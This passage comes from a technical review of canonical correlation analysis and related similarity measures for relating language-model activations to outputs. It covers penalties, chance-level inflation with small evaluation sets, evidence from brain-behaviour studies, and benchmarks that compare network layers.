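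Suppose that only s of the units and t of the outputs have nonzero true weights. Wu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error in B is at most a constant times

√(s t log(p + q) / n)

The bound on the error in the canonical weights is the same, except that it is divided by the smallest true correlation being estimated. The bound depends on the layer's width only through a logarithm, so doubling the width from 4,096 to 8,192 units raises it by about 4 per cent.

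The bound requires n to exceed an unspecified constant times s t log(p + q). With ten relevant units, two relevant outputs and a total of 4,101 columns, the product is 166 before the constant. A guarantee against selecting irrelevant units requires another factor of s + t, which raises the product to about 2,000 before the constant, and it also requires the relevant units to correlate only weakly with the irrelevant ones. The proofs assume Gaussian data whose covariance eigenvalues stay within fixed limits, and a layer with near-duplicate units fits the eigenvalue assumption poorly.

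In simulations with 400 items and up to 1,000 columns on each side, ECCAR remained accurate when the true weights were sparse enough. The competing methods were not reasonably accurate with 400 or more columns. These simulations place the signal in 5 to 15 columns, which fits ECCAR's assumption of sparsity.

Results on real data were more mixed. Wu and colleagues compared nine sparse fits relating 300 genes to 500 DNA methylation sites in 46 brain samples, half from people with an alcohol use disorder. ECCAR had the lowest held-out error and a held-out correlation of 0.40. One version of Witten's method reached 0.48, and two others had negative held-out correlations, one as low as −0.38. Each test fold contained about six people, so the ranking is uncertain, but the negative values show that a penalty alone does not guarantee a positive correlation on new items.

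When several units carry the same information, the lasso tends to keep one and drop the rest, even if all of them matter. Wu and colleagues suggest adding a ridge term or penalising known groups of columns together. Wells and colleagues find it hard to justify why the true weights should be sparse in real datasets at all. They assume instead that most pairs of columns are unrelated once all the other columns are held fixed. Their graphical CCA, built on that assumption, beat ridge and sparse CCA on most criteria in their own simulations. It is unclear whether the assumption suits a residual stream, where many components write to the same units.

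### Kernel and deep CCA

Kernel CCA looks for relations between nonlinear functions of the activations and of the outputs. It replaces the dot product between two items with another measure of similarity, called a kernel, such as one that decays with the distance between them, and it gives weights to items instead of units. With the ordinary dot product and a penalty on the implied unit weights, it gives the same result as the canonical ridge. With a flexible kernel, two or three columns are enough to fit any output on the evaluation items perfectly, so the penalty is essential even when there are few columns.

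Deep CCA passes each table through a neural network and trains both networks to make the results correlate. *Preventing Model Collapse in Deep Canonical Correlation Analysis by Noise Regularization* (2024) reports that a ridge stabilises the arithmetic but does not stop the networks' weights from becoming redundant. On CUB, a dataset of bird images, the ridge lowered performance and correlation with pure noise rose. The paper's method sets the ridge to zero and regularises with noise. A few hundred evaluation items are very little data for training two extra networks, so a linear method seems safer.

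### Results that depend on scaling and axes

Penalties make it possible to tell wide layers apart, but only by giving up plain CCA's invariance. The table shows how changing the activations' units affects each score.

| Method | All units × 10 | Some units × 10 | Axes rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CCA | same | same | same |
| Canonical ridge, fixed κ | changes | changes | same |
| SVCCA truncation | same | usually changes | same |
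| CKA | same | changes | same |
| Sparse CCA | depends on the version | changes | changes |

Multiplying all activations by ten multiplies their variances by 100, which makes a fixed ridge penalty κ a hundred times weaker relative to them. Setting κ as a multiple of the average variance avoids this problem.

Uneven scaling is harder to deal with, because language models often have a few units with extreme activations. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) describes these outlier dimensions as severe enough to make the remaining ones computationally insignificant. If one unit's activations are a thousand times as large as those of each of the other 4,095, it accounts for 99.6 per cent of the variance. The 99 per cent rule then keeps a single direction, and CCA relates the outputs to little more than that unit.

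Standardising every column first, as *Real Images, Worse Judgments* does, removes this problem but treats a unit that hardly ever changes the same as one that changes constantly. Neither choice is right in general, so it makes sense to run both. *Everyone Was Right* (2026), a study of how language models represent words, compared the two using measures other than CCA. In three models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, rescaling each dimension barely changed the results for part of speech. In the smallest model, one measure of the effect of part of speech went from 0.074 to 0.072.

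Rotating the activation axes matters only for the sparse methods. If an output depends on only one unit, the true weights have a single nonzero entry. After a random rotation of 4,096 axes, the same relation involves nearly all the new columns, with typical weights around 1/64. A lasso penalty will now handle the relation badly, although it is as simple as before. A finding that only twelve units matter therefore depends on both the direction and the choice of axes.

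Experiments can partly test whether a network's own axes deserve this special role. De Varda and colleagues compared models with each other and also matched single units of twelve language models to single points in brain scans. A random rotation lowered the average held-out correlation with the brain scans from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another, and the correlation fell for all twelve models in both. Matches to linguistic features such as syntax and emotional tone also weakened. As in the comparisons between models, the native axes' advantage is small. A sparse result would be more convincing if the same fit on randomly rotated activations needed many more columns or predicted held-out items less well.

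Sparse weights are often easier to interpret on the outputs than on the activations, because the output columns already have meanings. Wu and colleagues related document embeddings from a language model to word frequencies, and the sparse word weights were easy to read and much more informative than a short list of embedding coordinates would have been. One direction separated articles about computer hardware from articles about operating systems and graphics.

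### How well an unlimited penalty fits noise

Even a very strong penalty does not stop the in-sample correlation from overstating the true correlation. This happens even in the extreme case where the single output y is pure noise and the penalty on X is unlimited.

The weights are then proportional to Xᵀy, so the weighted sum of the activations is XXᵀy. Along each principal component of the sample, XXᵀ stretches y in proportion to the component's variance λᵢ. Since y is noise, it has on average an equal share in each of the n − 1 available directions. The correlation between y and its stretched copy is therefore about

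Σλᵢ / √((n − 1) Σλᵢ²)

The square of this is the sample's effective rank, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², divided by n − 1. The effective rank, also called the participation ratio, equals the number of directions when all have the same variance and approaches 1 when a single direction dominates.

The sample's effective rank is lower than the layer's true one. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that its reciprocal is roughly 1/n + 1/r, where r is the effective rank with unlimited items. (Their formula has a third term for neurons that nobody recorded, which drops out when X contains every unit.) A true effective rank of 4,096 shows up as about 191 on 200 items, and one of 50 shows up as 40. Putting this into the squared correlation, and ignoring the difference between n and n − 1, gives

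in-sample correlation with noise ≈ 1 / √(1 + n/r)

For 200 items:

| Effective rank r | Correlation with noise |
|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 |
| 200 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.22 |

A weaker penalty gives a higher noise correlation. For a finite κ, the same argument holds with the multipliers λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) in place of the variances, and the multipliers have a higher effective rank because they are more even. The table therefore gives the lowest average levels that a ridge of any strength can reach with one output. For fifty uncorrelated units of equal variance, an unlimited penalty lowers the chance level from 0.50 under plain CCA to only 0.45. Choosing among several outputs will usually raise the level again.

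The weights can nevertheless improve a great deal. Compare two layers of 4,096 uncorrelated units, again with 200 items, one output and an unlimited penalty. In the first layer all units have the same variance. In the second, ten units have variance 100 and the rest have variance 0.1, which gives an effective rank of about 20. For Gaussian data the approximate averages are:

| Layer and true relation | In-sample | Held-out |
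|---|---|---|
| Even variances, no relation | 0.98 | 0 |
| Even variances, true correlation 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Ten strong units, no relation | 0.30 | 0 |
| Ten strong units, 0.50 with a strong unit | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Ten strong units, 0.50 with a weak unit | 0.30 | 0.00 |

In the fourth row, the ridge weights predict new items almost as well as the true weights would, because the signal lies in high-variance directions. The in-sample correlation is still higher than the true one, and in the second and fifth rows it is indistinguishable from noise, even though the true correlation is 0.50. Only the held-out column shows whether the fitted weights predict new items.

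A low effective rank isn't necessarily good. One huge outlier unit brings r close to 1 and the noise correlation below 0.1, but only because the fit then ignores all the other units. *Variable-Width Transformers* proposes an architecture in which about 1,000 dimensions carry the activity in the middle layers. That figure counts units, not directions, so the effective rank in the sense used here is probably lower.

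Switching to CKA helps in some cases. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026), a critique of similarity measures in neuroscience, cites a 2024 analysis by Murphy and colleagues that found a bias pushing CKA towards its maximum when items are few and dimensions many. The argument about noise puts this bias at roughly the square root of the product of the two samples' effective ranks, divided by n − 1. With 200 items and a layer of effective rank 4,096, noise alone gives a CKA of about 0.15 for five uncorrelated outputs of equal variance, and about 0.87 for an answer embedding with 768 equally variable dimensions.

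Sparse methods can also find spurious correlations, because they search many units for the best matches. Among 4,096 unrelated units, the one that best matches a noise output on 200 items will typically correlate with it at about 0.27. A regression on the ten best units reaches a correlation of about 0.6 on those items, but its correlation with the output averages zero on new items.

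## How many items are enough: simulations and brain-behaviour studies

Neuroscientists use CCA to relate brain scans to questionnaires and test scores. Their data resemble an evaluation set with activations, with thousands of measurements of each brain, a few dozen measures of behaviour, and usually too few people. A few of their datasets now include many thousands of people, so they can check how a small-sample result changes as the sample grows.

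### Simulations with a known answer

With real data, nobody knows the true canonical correlation, so it is hard to tell how far off an estimate is. Helmer, Warrington and colleagues (2024), in *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares*, got round this by generating data to which they already knew the answer:

1. Give each table principal components whose variances decline as a power law.
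2. Pick a weighted sum at random on each side, rejecting any that has less than half the variance of an average component.
3. Set the true correlation between the two sums to a chosen value, such as 0.3, and leave the tables otherwise unrelated.
4. Draw n rows from the normal distribution with these covariances.

They ran CCA on the result and compared its output with the truth. Most simulations had between 2 and 64 columns on each side. For each setting, they tried 25 pairs of true weights and drew 100 datasets from each pair.

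The in-sample correlations were too high, and the cross-validated ones were too low by a similar amount. Cross-validation underestimates the correlation because it applies imperfect weights to new rows, where they give lower correlations than the true weights would. On average, the true correlation therefore lies between the two estimates, which converge as rows are added.

For CCA, the errors depended mainly on the true correlation and on the number of samples per feature. Doubling both the samples and the features left the errors about the same. Helmer and colleagues found that, at a true correlation of 0.3, an analyst needs about 50 samples per feature to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting the relation and to keep errors in the correlation, weights, weighted sums and loadings to at most 10 per cent. This standard is fairly lenient, because a 10 per cent error in the weights means an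 angle of 26° between the estimated and true weights (a cosine of 0.9).

Bao and colleagues' random-matrix formula gives almost the same number. With 50 samples per feature and the same number of features in both tables, it predicts that a true correlation of 0.30 will appear as 0.33 in-sample, 10 per cent too high.

In CCA, estimating the loadings took about as many samples as estimating the weights. In small samples, the estimated loadings tended towards the directions with the most variance, whatever the true relation was.

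PLS results were harder to interpret because the weights were often similar from one small sample to the next even when they were wrong. This similarity arose because the weights pointed towards the first principal component instead of the true weights. PLS needed more samples than CCA to estimate the weights accurately.

This matters for the canonical ridge too, since it approaches PLS as the penalty grows. Suppose the first component of a layer has 60 per cent of the variance and many small components share the rest. PLS weights fitted to an output of pure noise will typically have a cosine of about 0.6 with that component, compared with about 0.01 for a random direction among 4,096 units. A researcher who refits a heavily penalised model on different halves of the items may therefore find similar weights each time, even if they are unrelated to the outputs. Comparing the weights with the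 first principal component is a quick way to check for this.

### Stable weights at 20,000 people but not at 1,000

Helmer and colleagues looked for the same pattern in brain scans and behavioural measures from two real datasets, using 948 people from the Human Connectome Project and 20,000 from the UK Biobank. They reduced each table to 100 principal components. They then repeatedly drew two non-overlapping groups of people, fitted CCA to each group and compared the weights.

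| | Human Connectome Project | UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|
| People in the largest groups | 474 | 10,000 |
| Samples per feature in those groups | 2.4 | 50 |
| Agreement between the two groups' weights | low | nearly perfect |
| In-sample and cross-validated correlations | far apart | both about 0.5 |

The first dataset's CCA result was still significant (p = 0.001) in a permutation test, which compares the correlation with those from shuffled data, even though the weights changed from one group of people to another. A small p-value is evidence that some relation exists, but it gives very little information about whether the fitted weights describe that relation.

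Helmer's simulations assume normally distributed data and a single relation between the tables. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) doubted that simulated data could reproduce the complex relations among real variables, so *Stability test of canonical correlation analysis for studying brain-behavior relationships* uses only real data. They drew groups of 468 from 936 healthy adults in Tianjin and varied the number of brain components. To get a weaker relation, they removed the few personal measures that correlated strongly with the brain data. The results were stable only when there were enough people per variable and the relation was strong enough. They repeated the analysis on 700 people from the Human Connectome Project as a check.

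When the relation is weak, 50 samples per feature can be far too few. Nakua, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the stability and reproducibility of brain-behavior relationships*, related the thickness of 68 brain regions to behaviour in more than 9,000 children aged 9 to 11. One analysis used seven cognitive tests and the other used eleven parent-reported scores for psychological symptoms. Both had more than 100 children per feature, and both gave a significant first correlation.

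Nakua and colleagues split the children into random halves and fitted CCA to each. The two halves' loadings correlated at roughly 0.6 to 0.8 in the cognitive analysis, but the correlations centred on zero in the symptom analysis. The first canonical correlation for symptoms still generalised to children left out of the fit, so there is probably a weak relation, but CCA could not determine which variables contribute to it even with 9,191 children.

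They also tried restricting the symptom analysis to children with more pronounced problems. The correlation rose, but it was no longer significant. Wachter's edge, the level that the largest correlation reaches in pure noise, accounts for most of the rise:

| Behaviour data | Children | First canonical correlation | Approximate noise edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive tests | 9,034 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
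| Symptoms, all children | 9,191 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Symptoms, without zero scores | 5,196 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Symptoms, elevated total score | 1,016 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

The edge is approximate partly because the study used rank correlations. Inverting Bao and colleagues' formula gives estimates of the true correlations in the full samples of about 0.19 for the cognitive tests and 0.08 for the symptoms. An interpretability researcher could easily make the same mistake by keeping only the evaluation items with the most striking behaviour, seeing the correlation rise from 0.13 to 0.33, and concluding that the relation is stronger among those items.

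### Published correlations track the sample size

If small samples inflate CCA correlations this much, the inflation should be visible in published results. Helmer and colleagues collected 100 CCA results from 31 publications that related brain scans to behaviour or demographics. Most had fewer than ten samples per feature, typically about five. The number of samples per feature alone predicted the reported correlation with an R² of 0.83, although the studies used different scans, questionnaires and groups of people.

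Most of the results were compatible with true correlations anywhere from 0 to about 0.5, so the relations may still be real, but the results give little information about their strength. With two equally wide tables and five samples per feature, noise alone can produce a correlation of about 0.60. Helmer and colleagues add that some researchers may have tried several analyses and reported the one with the highest correlation, which would push the published values up further.

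*Multivariate brain-behaviour associations in psychiatric disorders* (Vieira, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 39 studies that applied CCA or PLS to conditions such as depression, autism and psychosis. The reviewers rated 80 per cent of the studies at high risk of bias for having fewer than ten people per feature, and 68 per cent for testing the result only on the people used to fit it. Four of the studies related brain connectivity to behaviour across several diagnoses, and three of those found no significant association. The reviewers note that these three were among the most rigorous, because they tested their models on people not used to fit them.

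In a well-known 2017 study of depression, Drysdale and colleagues applied CCA to brain connectivity and 17 symptoms in 220 patients, and used the resulting weighted sums to sort the patients into four subtypes. The first two canonical correlations were 0.95 and 0.91. Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, followed the same procedure with 187 other patients. They kept the 150 connectivity measures, out of 37,675, that correlated best with any symptom, and then ran CCA on those and the 17 symptoms.

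The correlations were 0.99 and 0.97, but they averaged only 0.07 and −0.07 in ten-fold cross-validation with the selection repeated inside every fold. Leaving out a single patient changed the loadings dramatically.

The result of the significance test depended on whether it accounted for the selection step. A standard formula that ignored selection gave p < 0.0001. When Dinga and colleagues shuffled the symptoms and repeated both the selection and the CCA each time, they got p = 0.64 for the first correlation. Even without selection, noise would have produced a correlation close to 0.99 from tables of this size. The noise edge for the original study's table sizes is also about 0.99, above the 0.95 that study reported.

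Dinga and colleagues caution that their failure to find the subtypes doesn't rule them out, because their patients had milder illness, some had anxiety without depression, and the symptom questionnaire was different. The original study also had indirect support for the subtypes. It assigned 92 further patients to them from brain scans alone, and these patients' symptoms resembled those of the original groups. But the high canonical correlations themselves were not evidence for the subtypes.

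The same mistake is easy to make with a language model. A researcher with 4,096 units and 200 items might first keep the 150 units that correlate best with the outputs, then split the items for cross-validation. The researcher has then used the held-out items to choose the units, so the held-out correlation will be too high.

### Fewer columns, or a penalty

The easiest way to get more samples per feature is to use fewer features. Vieira and colleagues did this with 842 people from the Human Connectome Project, whose data had given Helmer and colleagues unstable weights. They reduced the thickness of 68 brain regions to five components and related those to 11 cognitive tests, which gave them 52.6 people per feature. The average correlation was 0.28 in-sample and 0.21 out of sample, and weights from repeated fits had an average cosine of 0.79. The brain measures differ from Helmer's, so the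 comparison isn't exact, but going from 200 columns to 16 seems to account for most of the difference.

Dropping components can also lose part of the relation. In the UK Biobank, Helmer and colleagues found that the correlation rose steeply up to about ten behavioural components and then levelled off, while for brain components it levelled off at 20 to 40. Most of the 200 components in their main analysis therefore contributed little beyond noise. They advise against any fixed number of components, including the 100 they used themselves. A method that picked 68 brain and 32 behavioural components for the Human Connectome Project improved the cross-validated correlation and the stability of the weights.

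Penalties are the alternative when there are far more variables than people. *Canonical Correlation Analysis and Partial Least Squares for Identifying Brain–Behavior Associations* (Mihalik, Chapman and colleagues, 2022) compares the common variants on simulated data and on two real datasets of more than 500 people each. It uses two versions of each dataset, one with about 1 to 10 samples per variable and one with only 0.01 to 0.1. The earlier example of 4,096 units, ten outputs and 300 items falls in the second range.

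The software documentation that goes with this work, MLNL's *Background*, covers three variants that suit such data: CCA on principal components, the canonical ridge and sparse PLS. It recommends choosing the number of components or the penalty as follows:

1. Set aside a fifth of the rows as a holdout set.
2. Split the remaining rows many times into a larger training part and a smaller validation part.
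3. Fit each candidate setting on the training parts and keep the one with the highest average correlation on the validation parts.
4. Score the chosen model on the holdout set.

This keeps the choice of penalty from inflating the final score, but it leaves few items for training and testing. With 200 items, the holdout set has 40 and each training part has only 128. Two unrelated columns of 40 values have a correlation beyond ±0.31 about one time in twenty, so a single holdout set of this size can confirm only fairly strong relations. Repeating the outer split makes the result depend less on which items are held out, but the splits overlap, so they aren't independent tests.

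*Multiple Holdouts With Stability* (2020) adds a second criterion, the similarity of the weights across training sets. The study related brain volumes at every point of the scan to individual questionnaire answers in 345 adolescents and young adults, so it had far fewer people than columns. Sparse PLS and kernel CCA both found two relations. *A cross-cohort replicable and heritable latent dimension*, which used the canonical ridge, also reports a relation between behaviour and brain structure that replicated across cohorts. These results suggest that a penalised fit can find a real relation with very few samples per feature, but they don't establish how often it succeeds. Helmer's results for PLS are a reason to treat similar weights only as a supplement to the held-out correlation.

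Helmer and colleagues tentatively conclude from their supplementary simulations that the advantage of sparse CCA over plain CCA may depend on the true weights. The code in gemmr's *Sparse CCA*, part of the software that accompanies their paper, uses Witten and colleagues' method for sparse CCA. It compares the sample sizes that sparse and plain CCA need, with 4 to 64 columns per side and true correlations from 0.3 to 0.9. The simulations use at least four samples per feature, so they don't cover a layer with thousands of units and a few hundred items, where sparsity would help most.

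### From people to prompts

Fifty components and five outputs make 55 features, so a researcher would need 2,750 items to have 50 samples per feature. With 200 items there are 3.6 samples per feature, slightly fewer than in the typical published brain study. Keeping to 50 samples per feature with 200 items would allow only four features in total, such as three components and one output. Using all 4,096 units instead of components would take about 205,000 items.

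Those numbers assume a true correlation of 0.3, which is high for brains and behaviour. Helmer and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the average out-of-sample correlation was 0.17. A network computes its outputs from its activations, so the true correlations may be much stronger, in which case far fewer items are enough. If we require only that the in-sample correlation be at most 10 per cent too high, the formula of Bao and colleagues gives about 800 items for 50 components and five outputs at a true correlation of 0.5, about 280 at 0.7, and more than 26,000 at 0.1. Helmer's full standard, which includes the error in the weights, may be stricter.

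With a single output, the expected correlations are easy to work out. For 50 components and Gaussian data they are approximately:

| True correlation | 200 items: in-sample | 200 items: held-out | 2,750 items: in-sample | 2,750 items: held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

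At a true correlation of 0.90, 200 items work nearly as well as 2,750. At 0.30, the in-sample value is almost twice the true value, and the held-out value is half of it. A researcher who doesn't know the true correlation can use the gap between the in-sample and held-out values to get some idea of whether the evaluation set is large enough.

The true correlation in these calculations is the correlation that the chosen components can capture, which may be low if the outputs depend on a direction with little variance. Helmer's simulations exclude this case by design, since they reject weighted sums with very little variance. The brain studies therefore don't show how many items are needed to find a strong but low-variance signal.

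Activations also have an advantage in measurement, because running a model twice on the same prompt gives the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences. When a person fills in a questionnaire or goes through a scanner twice, the values differ, and this noise weakens every correlation. Suppose error-free brain and behavioural measures would correlate at 0.8, but only 50 per cent of the variance in the recorded brain measure and 70 per cent in the recorded behavioural one is genuine. The recorded measures then correlate at 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.7), or about 0.47, and the analyst needs roughly six times as many people for the same relative accuracy.

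The outputs can still be noisy. If the model samples its answers at random, or a human or another model grades them, a second run may give a different score. Averaging several answers per prompt reduces this noise. But even noise-free measurement does not lower the chance level, because 50 components fit a random output equally well whether or not they are measured with noise.

More prompts are also much easier to get than more people. Helmer and colleagues consider samples as large as the UK Biobank's infeasible for a typical brain-imaging study, whereas running a language model on 2,750 prompts is routine. Evaluation sets stay small for other reasons, such as when experts are expensive to hire for writing questions and grading answers, or when the behaviour being studied is rare. If a program can score the answers, collecting a few thousand items will often be a better use of effort than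 refining the penalty.

The usual way to produce many prompts quickly is to fill in a template or reword existing questions, but the resulting items are not independent. Brain researchers have the same problem when participants are related. Nakua and colleagues kept only one child per family. The Human Connectome Project includes many siblings, so Helmer and colleagues allowed only shuffles that respected family structure in their test on its full functional-scan dataset.

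A standard correction from survey statistics gives an idea of the cost. Suppose each question appears in m wordings. Let a be the correlation between the activation scores of two wordings of the same question, and b the correlation between their output scores. If activations and outputs are otherwise unrelated, the chance correlation between the two scores is as large as it would be with

n / (1 + (m − 1)ab)

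independent items. Take 2,750 items made from 275 questions in ten wordings each, with a = 0.9 and b = 0.8. They are worth about 370 independent items, or 6.7 per feature instead of 50. If the outputs vary a lot between wordings, so that b is only 0.2, the same set is worth about 1,050. Rewording is thus most useful when the model's behaviour is sensitive to the wording, and otherwise the researcher needs new questions.

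## Experiments that compare networks with CCA

Researchers can train the same network twice from different random starting weights and know which layer of one copy corresponds to which layer of the other. This lets them test a comparison method in a way that brain data don't allow. The second network's activations replace the outputs in Y, and a good method should give corresponding layers the highest similarity scores. Success shows that the method can recover a known correspondence between two sets of activations, but not that any direction in the activations is tied to the model's outputs.

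### Keeping only the directions that two networks share

Raghu and colleagues came closest to testing that link when they introduced SVCCA. They trained two convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They applied SVCCA to the same layer in both networks and ranked the resulting directions. Then they projected the layer's activations onto the top k directions, removing everything else, and measured the network's accuracy without retraining it.

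Keeping only 25 directions of a 512-unit layer gave nearly the same accuracy as keeping the full layer. Matching that accuracy with individual units took far more than 25, whether they were chosen at random or for having the highest activations. Keeping 100 units chosen to match the top 20 directions gave lower accuracy than keeping the 20 directions themselves, so each direction is spread over at least five units on average.

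A classifier with ten classes has ten logits. If these are weighted sums of the layer's activations, ten directions are enough to reproduce them exactly, however wide the layer is. More interestingly, SVCCA found a nearly sufficient set of directions from the agreement between two networks, without using the labels or the logits. Both comparisons used single units, though, so they don't rule out that the 25 largest principal components would have done just as well. The accuracy was also measured with all 25 directions together, so it doesn't show what any one of them does.

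### Weighting the correlations

SVCCA's score is the unweighted average of the canonical correlations that remain after truncation. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio argued in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) that this average gives noise too much influence. They compared layers during training with the same layers at the end of training and found that many canonical correlations kept changing well after the network's performance had levelled off. The 100 directions that settled earliest stayed stable, while the 100 least settled kept drifting.

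Their remedy, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), leaves the fit alone and changes the average:

1. Run CCA and scale each weighted sum of X to length one.
2. Take the dot product of each weighted sum with every column of X, and add up the absolute values.
3. Divide these totals by their overall sum, so that they add up to one.
4. Average the canonical correlations, using the results of step 3 as weights.

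PWCCA gives more weight to a correlation when its weighted sum of X accounts for more of the original activations. These weights come from X alone, so swapping the two tables changes the score. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring both the correlations and the dot products used to compute the weights turns PWCCA into the R² of a regression that predicts X from Y.

Morcos and colleagues tested the weighting on artificial data with 2,000 items and 200 units per network. The two networks shared some strong signals, up to a rotation, and each had its own weaker noise in the remaining directions. As the number of shared directions fell, the plain average fell too, while PWCCA stayed fairly level and SVCCA came in between. Chance correlations raise the plain average at this sample size. If 20 of the 200 directions were shared, the average would be 0.10 with unlimited items, but Wachter's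 result for noise implies about 0.33 with 2,000.

Projection weighting can't correct for a small evaluation set. When both layers are wide enough to make every canonical correlation 1, the weighted average is 1 whatever the weights.

Morcos and colleagues trained five copies of a network on CIFAR-10 with correct labels and five with randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. In the early layers, all the networks were about equally similar. In later layers, the networks trained on correct labels were more similar to one another than the memorising networks were. The memorising networks were no more similar to each other than to those trained on correct labels. Unweighted CCA gave the same broad pattern but did not show a rise in similarity over the last two layers of the networks trained on correct labels.

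At the output layer, the memorising networks agreed almost perfectly on training images, because all of them had learned the same shuffled labels. On test images, only the networks trained on correct labels agreed. An evaluation set that overlaps with the training data could therefore make two models look alike when they behave quite differently on new items.

Morcos and colleagues also compared 200 networks trained with various learning rates. Grouping the networks by CCA distance gave five clusters, which almost perfectly matched those from an earlier study that deleted filters and measured the damage. This agreement is encouraging because deletion measures an effect on the outputs. But the agreement concerns whole networks, and differences in learning rate could produce both sets of clusters even if no particular direction were responsible.

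### Matching layers between networks

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten small image networks that differed only in their starting weights, so layers at the same depth were known to correspond. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer in another, and their score was how often the two layers were at the same depth. They repeated the test with ten Transformer encoders trained to translate English into German, each with 12 sublayers. The Transformer figures below are ranges over four places in the sublayer where one can record activations.

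| Method | Image networks, % correct | Transformers, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | about 11 | about 8 |
| CCA, average correlation | 1.4 | 85–95 |
| CCA, average squared correlation | 10.6 | 88–95 |
| SVCCA, average correlation | 9.9 | 76–90 |
| SVCCA, average squared correlation | 15.1 | 85–91 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87–96 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 37–84 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 74–96 |

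On the image networks, plain CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA did little better than guessing, and the average correlation did much worse. Kornblith and colleagues tried a range of truncation thresholds for SVCCA, but none revealed the layer structure.

CCA with squared correlations, regression and CKA correspond to increasingly heavy penalties in the canonical ridge. Accuracy on the image networks rises from 10.6 to 45.4 to 99.3 per cent across the three methods, which is strong evidence that taking some account of variance helps there. In the layer just before the logits, Kornblith and colleagues found about ten high-variance directions that two image networks share, one per class. SVCCA keeps these directions but gives them no more weight than the others that pass the threshold.

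With the Transformers, by contrast, regression usually did worse than plain CCA, and CKA did worse than plain CCA at three of the four places. Truncation lowered CCA's accuracy in all eight comparisons (two ways of averaging at four places).

CKA's accuracy also depended heavily on the scale of the units. Each sublayer includes a step that multiplies each unit by its own constant. This step does not affect CCA, so its accuracy stayed the same, but CKA's accuracy rose from 78.6 per cent before the step to 95.6 per cent after it.

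### Why CCA failed on one kind of network and not the other

The obvious explanation is the number of samples per feature. Kornblith and colleagues compared the Transformers on 75,804 tokens. They do not give the width of the layers, but at a typical width of 512 units, comparing two layers would give 74 samples per feature. For the image networks, they used the CIFAR-10 training set, which has 50,000 images. A convolutional layer has one activation for each filter at each position, so the first layers have 16,384 features if each activation counts as one. Comparing two such layers gives only 1.5 samples per feature.

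But a shortage of items in the correct pairs cannot fully explain the low accuracy. The last layer before the logits has only 64 units, so comparing it with its counterpart gives about 390 samples per feature. This layer is one of nine, so an overall accuracy of 1.4 per cent means that matching by average correlation was correct for this layer at most 13 per cent of the time.

The trouble probably comes from the wrong pairs. The chance level of the average squared correlation, p/(n − 1), depends on the wider table, so a 64-unit layer would get these scores from pure noise:

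| Layer in the other network | Units | Average squared correlation by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 16,384 | 0.33 |
| 3 to 5 | 8,192 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 0.08 |
| 7 and 8 | 2,304 | 0.05 |
| 9, the correct match | 64 | 0.001 |

Wide layers have an advantage unrelated to what they represent. This advantage is probably larger with real activations, because a wide early layer retains much of the image and can predict a good deal about any later layer. The Transformer's layers all have the same width, so no candidate layer has this advantage.

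The two experiments differ in architecture, task, width and number of items, so comparing them cannot show how much each factor matters. Researchers comparing layers of different widths should at least use the same number of principal components for each layer, or compare each score with its own chance level.

The Transformer result is also weak evidence that CCA works on small evaluation sets. Each of the 75,804 tokens was a row, but they came from only 3,000 sentences, so there were fewer independent items than rows. With 200 items, one row per item and 512 units, plain CCA would give every layer the same score (Theorem 1 of Kornblith and colleagues), and its matching accuracy would drop from about 90 per cent to chance.

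### Results from a broader benchmark

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, compared 24 similarity measures on networks for graphs, language and images. Their tests include two from the CCA family, SVCCA with a 99 per cent threshold and PWCCA. In one test, they trained groups of five networks on labels with different amounts of randomisation, then checked whether networks from the same group looked more alike than networks from different groups. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and with three groups random scores would give about 0.29. Their published examples, with samples per feature worked out from the sizes of the datasets and layers, are:

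| Network | Samples per feature | PWCCA | SVCCA | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE (graphs) | 19.5 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| BERT (language) | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ResNet18 (images) | 4.9 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The BERT example resembles the situation of a researcher with a small evaluation set. Its data have 872 rows, one for each sentence from film reviews, and 768 units. By the dimension count, at least 665 of the 768 canonical correlations are exactly 1 for any two networks. PWCCA performs no better than chance, but truncation helps a great deal.

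Klabunde and colleagues fine-tuned ten BERT models that differed only in their random seeds, and checked whether models with more similar outputs also had more similar activations. The rank correlation was 0.47 for SVCCA and 0.48 for CKA, but −0.32 for PWCCA, whose similarity scores tended to be higher when the models' outputs differed more.

Truncation did not always help. Klabunde and colleagues also trained networks on images with a coloured dot that revealed the class to varying degrees, then tried to separate the networks that relied on the dot from those that didn't. PWCCA scored 0.99 and SVCCA only 0.55. In BERT, PWCCA ordered the layers of a single model perfectly by their distance from each other, while SVCCA's ordering had a rank correlation of 0.64. The roughly 100 correlations that the dimension count does not force to 1, or the weights that PWCCA gives them, evidently contain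 some information. Ordering the layers of one network is easier than comparing two networks, though, because each BERT block adds its result to the activations of the block before.

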